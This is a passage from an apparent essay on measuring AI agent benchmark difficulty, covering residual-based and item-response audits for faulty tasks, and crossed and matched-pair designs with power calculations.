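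Difficulty bands should be based on task features or other agents' results. If an evaluator sorts tasks by one agent's own results, the "hard" band will include tasks that the agent failed by bad luck, and the agent's score on that band will tend to rise on the next run even if the agent hasn't improved. Each band also needs enough tasks to measure the pass rate precisely. If 500 tasks are split into four equal bands, each band has 125, and a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

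### Using residuals to find faulty tasks

A prediction can be useful even when it is wrong, because a large error may point to a faulty task. Krsteski and Meyer calculate

residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

with both difficulties measured in standard deviations within the benchmark. A large positive residual means that agents found the task harder than its features suggest, perhaps because the tests require something the description leaves out. A large negative one means that it was unexpectedly easy, perhaps because the models had seen the answer in training or the tests accept incomplete work.

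Two Django tasks that OpenAI had discussed illustrate this. The tests for `django-14725` require the unmentioned parameter `edit_only`. Its observed difficulty was 1.46 and its predicted difficulty 0.05, a residual of +1.41. GPT-5.2 could reproduce the fix for `django-11451` from memory. Its observed difficulty was −0.51 and its predicted difficulty 0.05, a residual of −0.56. The first task was harder than predicted and the second easier, as one would expect from their faults.

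This is weak evidence that the method works. Krsteski and Meyer took both tasks from an audit that had already found the problems. The tasks had the same predicted difficulty, so sorting them by observed difficulty would have given the same result. If residuals follow a bell curve, a predictor this accurate would give roughly 30 of the benchmark's 500 tasks a residual above +1.41 and about 135 one below −0.56. An auditor might check 30 tasks, but a list of 135 doesn't narrow the search much.

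A residual also combines causes that push in opposite directions. Missing information made `django-14725` hard for most agents, but GPT-5.2's memory of later Django releases helped it succeed. If a task has both problems, their effects could cancel out and leave a residual near zero, so the audit would miss it.

Any residual audit should therefore have to beat OpenAI's simpler method of reviewing tasks that a strong model often failed. Engineers found material problems in 59.4% of 138 such tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected correct fixes. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, and human reviewers judged 249 of them (87%)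 to be broken.

Which models fail can be more informative than how many do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to give the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong official answers, according to a consensus of strong models that GPT-5.4 summarised. The simpler method of counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer was right 91.5% of the time.

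These were multiple-choice questions and comparisons between two or more responses, where a strong model can consistently choose an answer that the benchmark wrongly marks as incorrect. On an agent task with an impossible test, strong and weak agents all fail, so this pattern doesn't appear. The method could still help with tasks that weak agents pass and strong ones fail, perhaps because the tests accept a crude fix but reject a better one.

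All these audits need rollouts, so they can identify faulty tasks only after the first run. Removing those tasks can still keep them from distorting the next version of a predictor.

### A crossed design

Existing benchmarks make it hard to separate the effects of novelty, depth and dependency, because hard tasks often have more of all three. Evaluators could instead deliberately vary each feature when they write tasks. Ge and colleagues similarly suggest using tasks that differ in only one respect to find out what causes difficulty, not just what predicts it.

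Consider a set of data-processing tasks that always have eight steps. Each feature has two levels:

| Feature | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A widely used software library | An invented library, with documentation |
| Depth | Four separate chains of two steps | One chain of eight steps |
| Dependency | Each chain has its own data format | All steps share a format, and later steps force changes to it |

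Each step in a chain depends on the one before it, so depth always brings some dependency. The dependency feature covers only the constraints beyond these. Keeping every task at eight steps prevents the amount of work from changing with depth.

Crossing the features means writing tasks for all eight combinations of high and low novelty, depth and dependency. With 120 tasks, each combination has 15, and each feature is high in 60 tasks and low in the other 60. The effect of novelty is the difference in pass rate between the 60 high-novelty tasks and the 60 low-novelty tasks. The evaluator can measure the effects of depth and dependency in the same way, using the same 120 tasks.

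If pass rates are around 50% and the agent attempts each task once, the 95% margin on a feature's effect is

1.96 × √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60) = 0.18

or 18 percentage points. If novel tasks had a pass rate 15 points lower, the true effect could be anywhere from a 33-point drop to a 3-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points, the evaluator would need 7.85/0.10², or about 785 tasks. Snodin's wide intervals came from about 160.

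Testing whether one feature strengthens the effect of another is even harder. COCOMO II assumes that novelty matters more on large projects, and the equivalent for agents would be that it matters more on deep tasks. To test this, the evaluator has to compare the effect of novelty on deep tasks with its effect on shallow ones. This doubles the margin of error to 36 points, and detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects takes about 3,140 tasks.

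Running each task more often reduces the uncertainty only slightly. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, the spread of pass rates implies a correlation of about 0.8 between two attempts at the same task, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the evaluator chose. With that correlation, making five attempts per task instead of one would lower the margin of error only from 18 points to 16, at five times the cost.

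Matched pairs are a better way to reduce the margin. The evaluator writes one task in two versions that differ only in the feature of interest, such as the same report built with a familiar library and with an invented one. If the underlying problem is unusually hard, it is hard in both versions, and the difference between them cancels much of that out. The benefit depends on how strongly the results of the two versions correlate:

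| Correlation between versions | Margin with 60 pairs | Runs needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmatched) | 18 points | 785 |
| 0.5 | 13 points | 393 |
| 0.8 | 8 points | 157 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic, since it means the two versions behave almost like two attempts at one task. With a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator still needs only half as many runs.

To test all three features this way, an evaluator could write 15 underlying problems in eight versions each. This would still give 120 tasks and 60 pairs for each feature, but 15 problems may not be typical. In Smékal's experiment, cutting a detailed description down to a short user story raised the cost by 13% on one task and 115% on another. Writing 30 problems in four versions each, and choosing a different set of four for different problems, would test twice as many problems with the same number of runs.

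Smékal's experiment also shows why tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so a better description could hardly raise its success rate. Evaluators could try a few tasks on the agent first and adjust the number of steps until it succeeds about half the time. They would have to repeat this for stronger agents.

The turn limit also needs care. Smékal first stopped runs after 60 turns, which cut off runs with sparse descriptions more often than others. When he repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120, the agent completed 108 of them. In the crossed design, a low limit could make depth look harmful when the agent only needed more turns.

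Finally, the evaluator should time people on a sample of both versions. If people take equally long on both but the agent fails more often on one, the feature helps predict agent failure in a way that human completion time does not.
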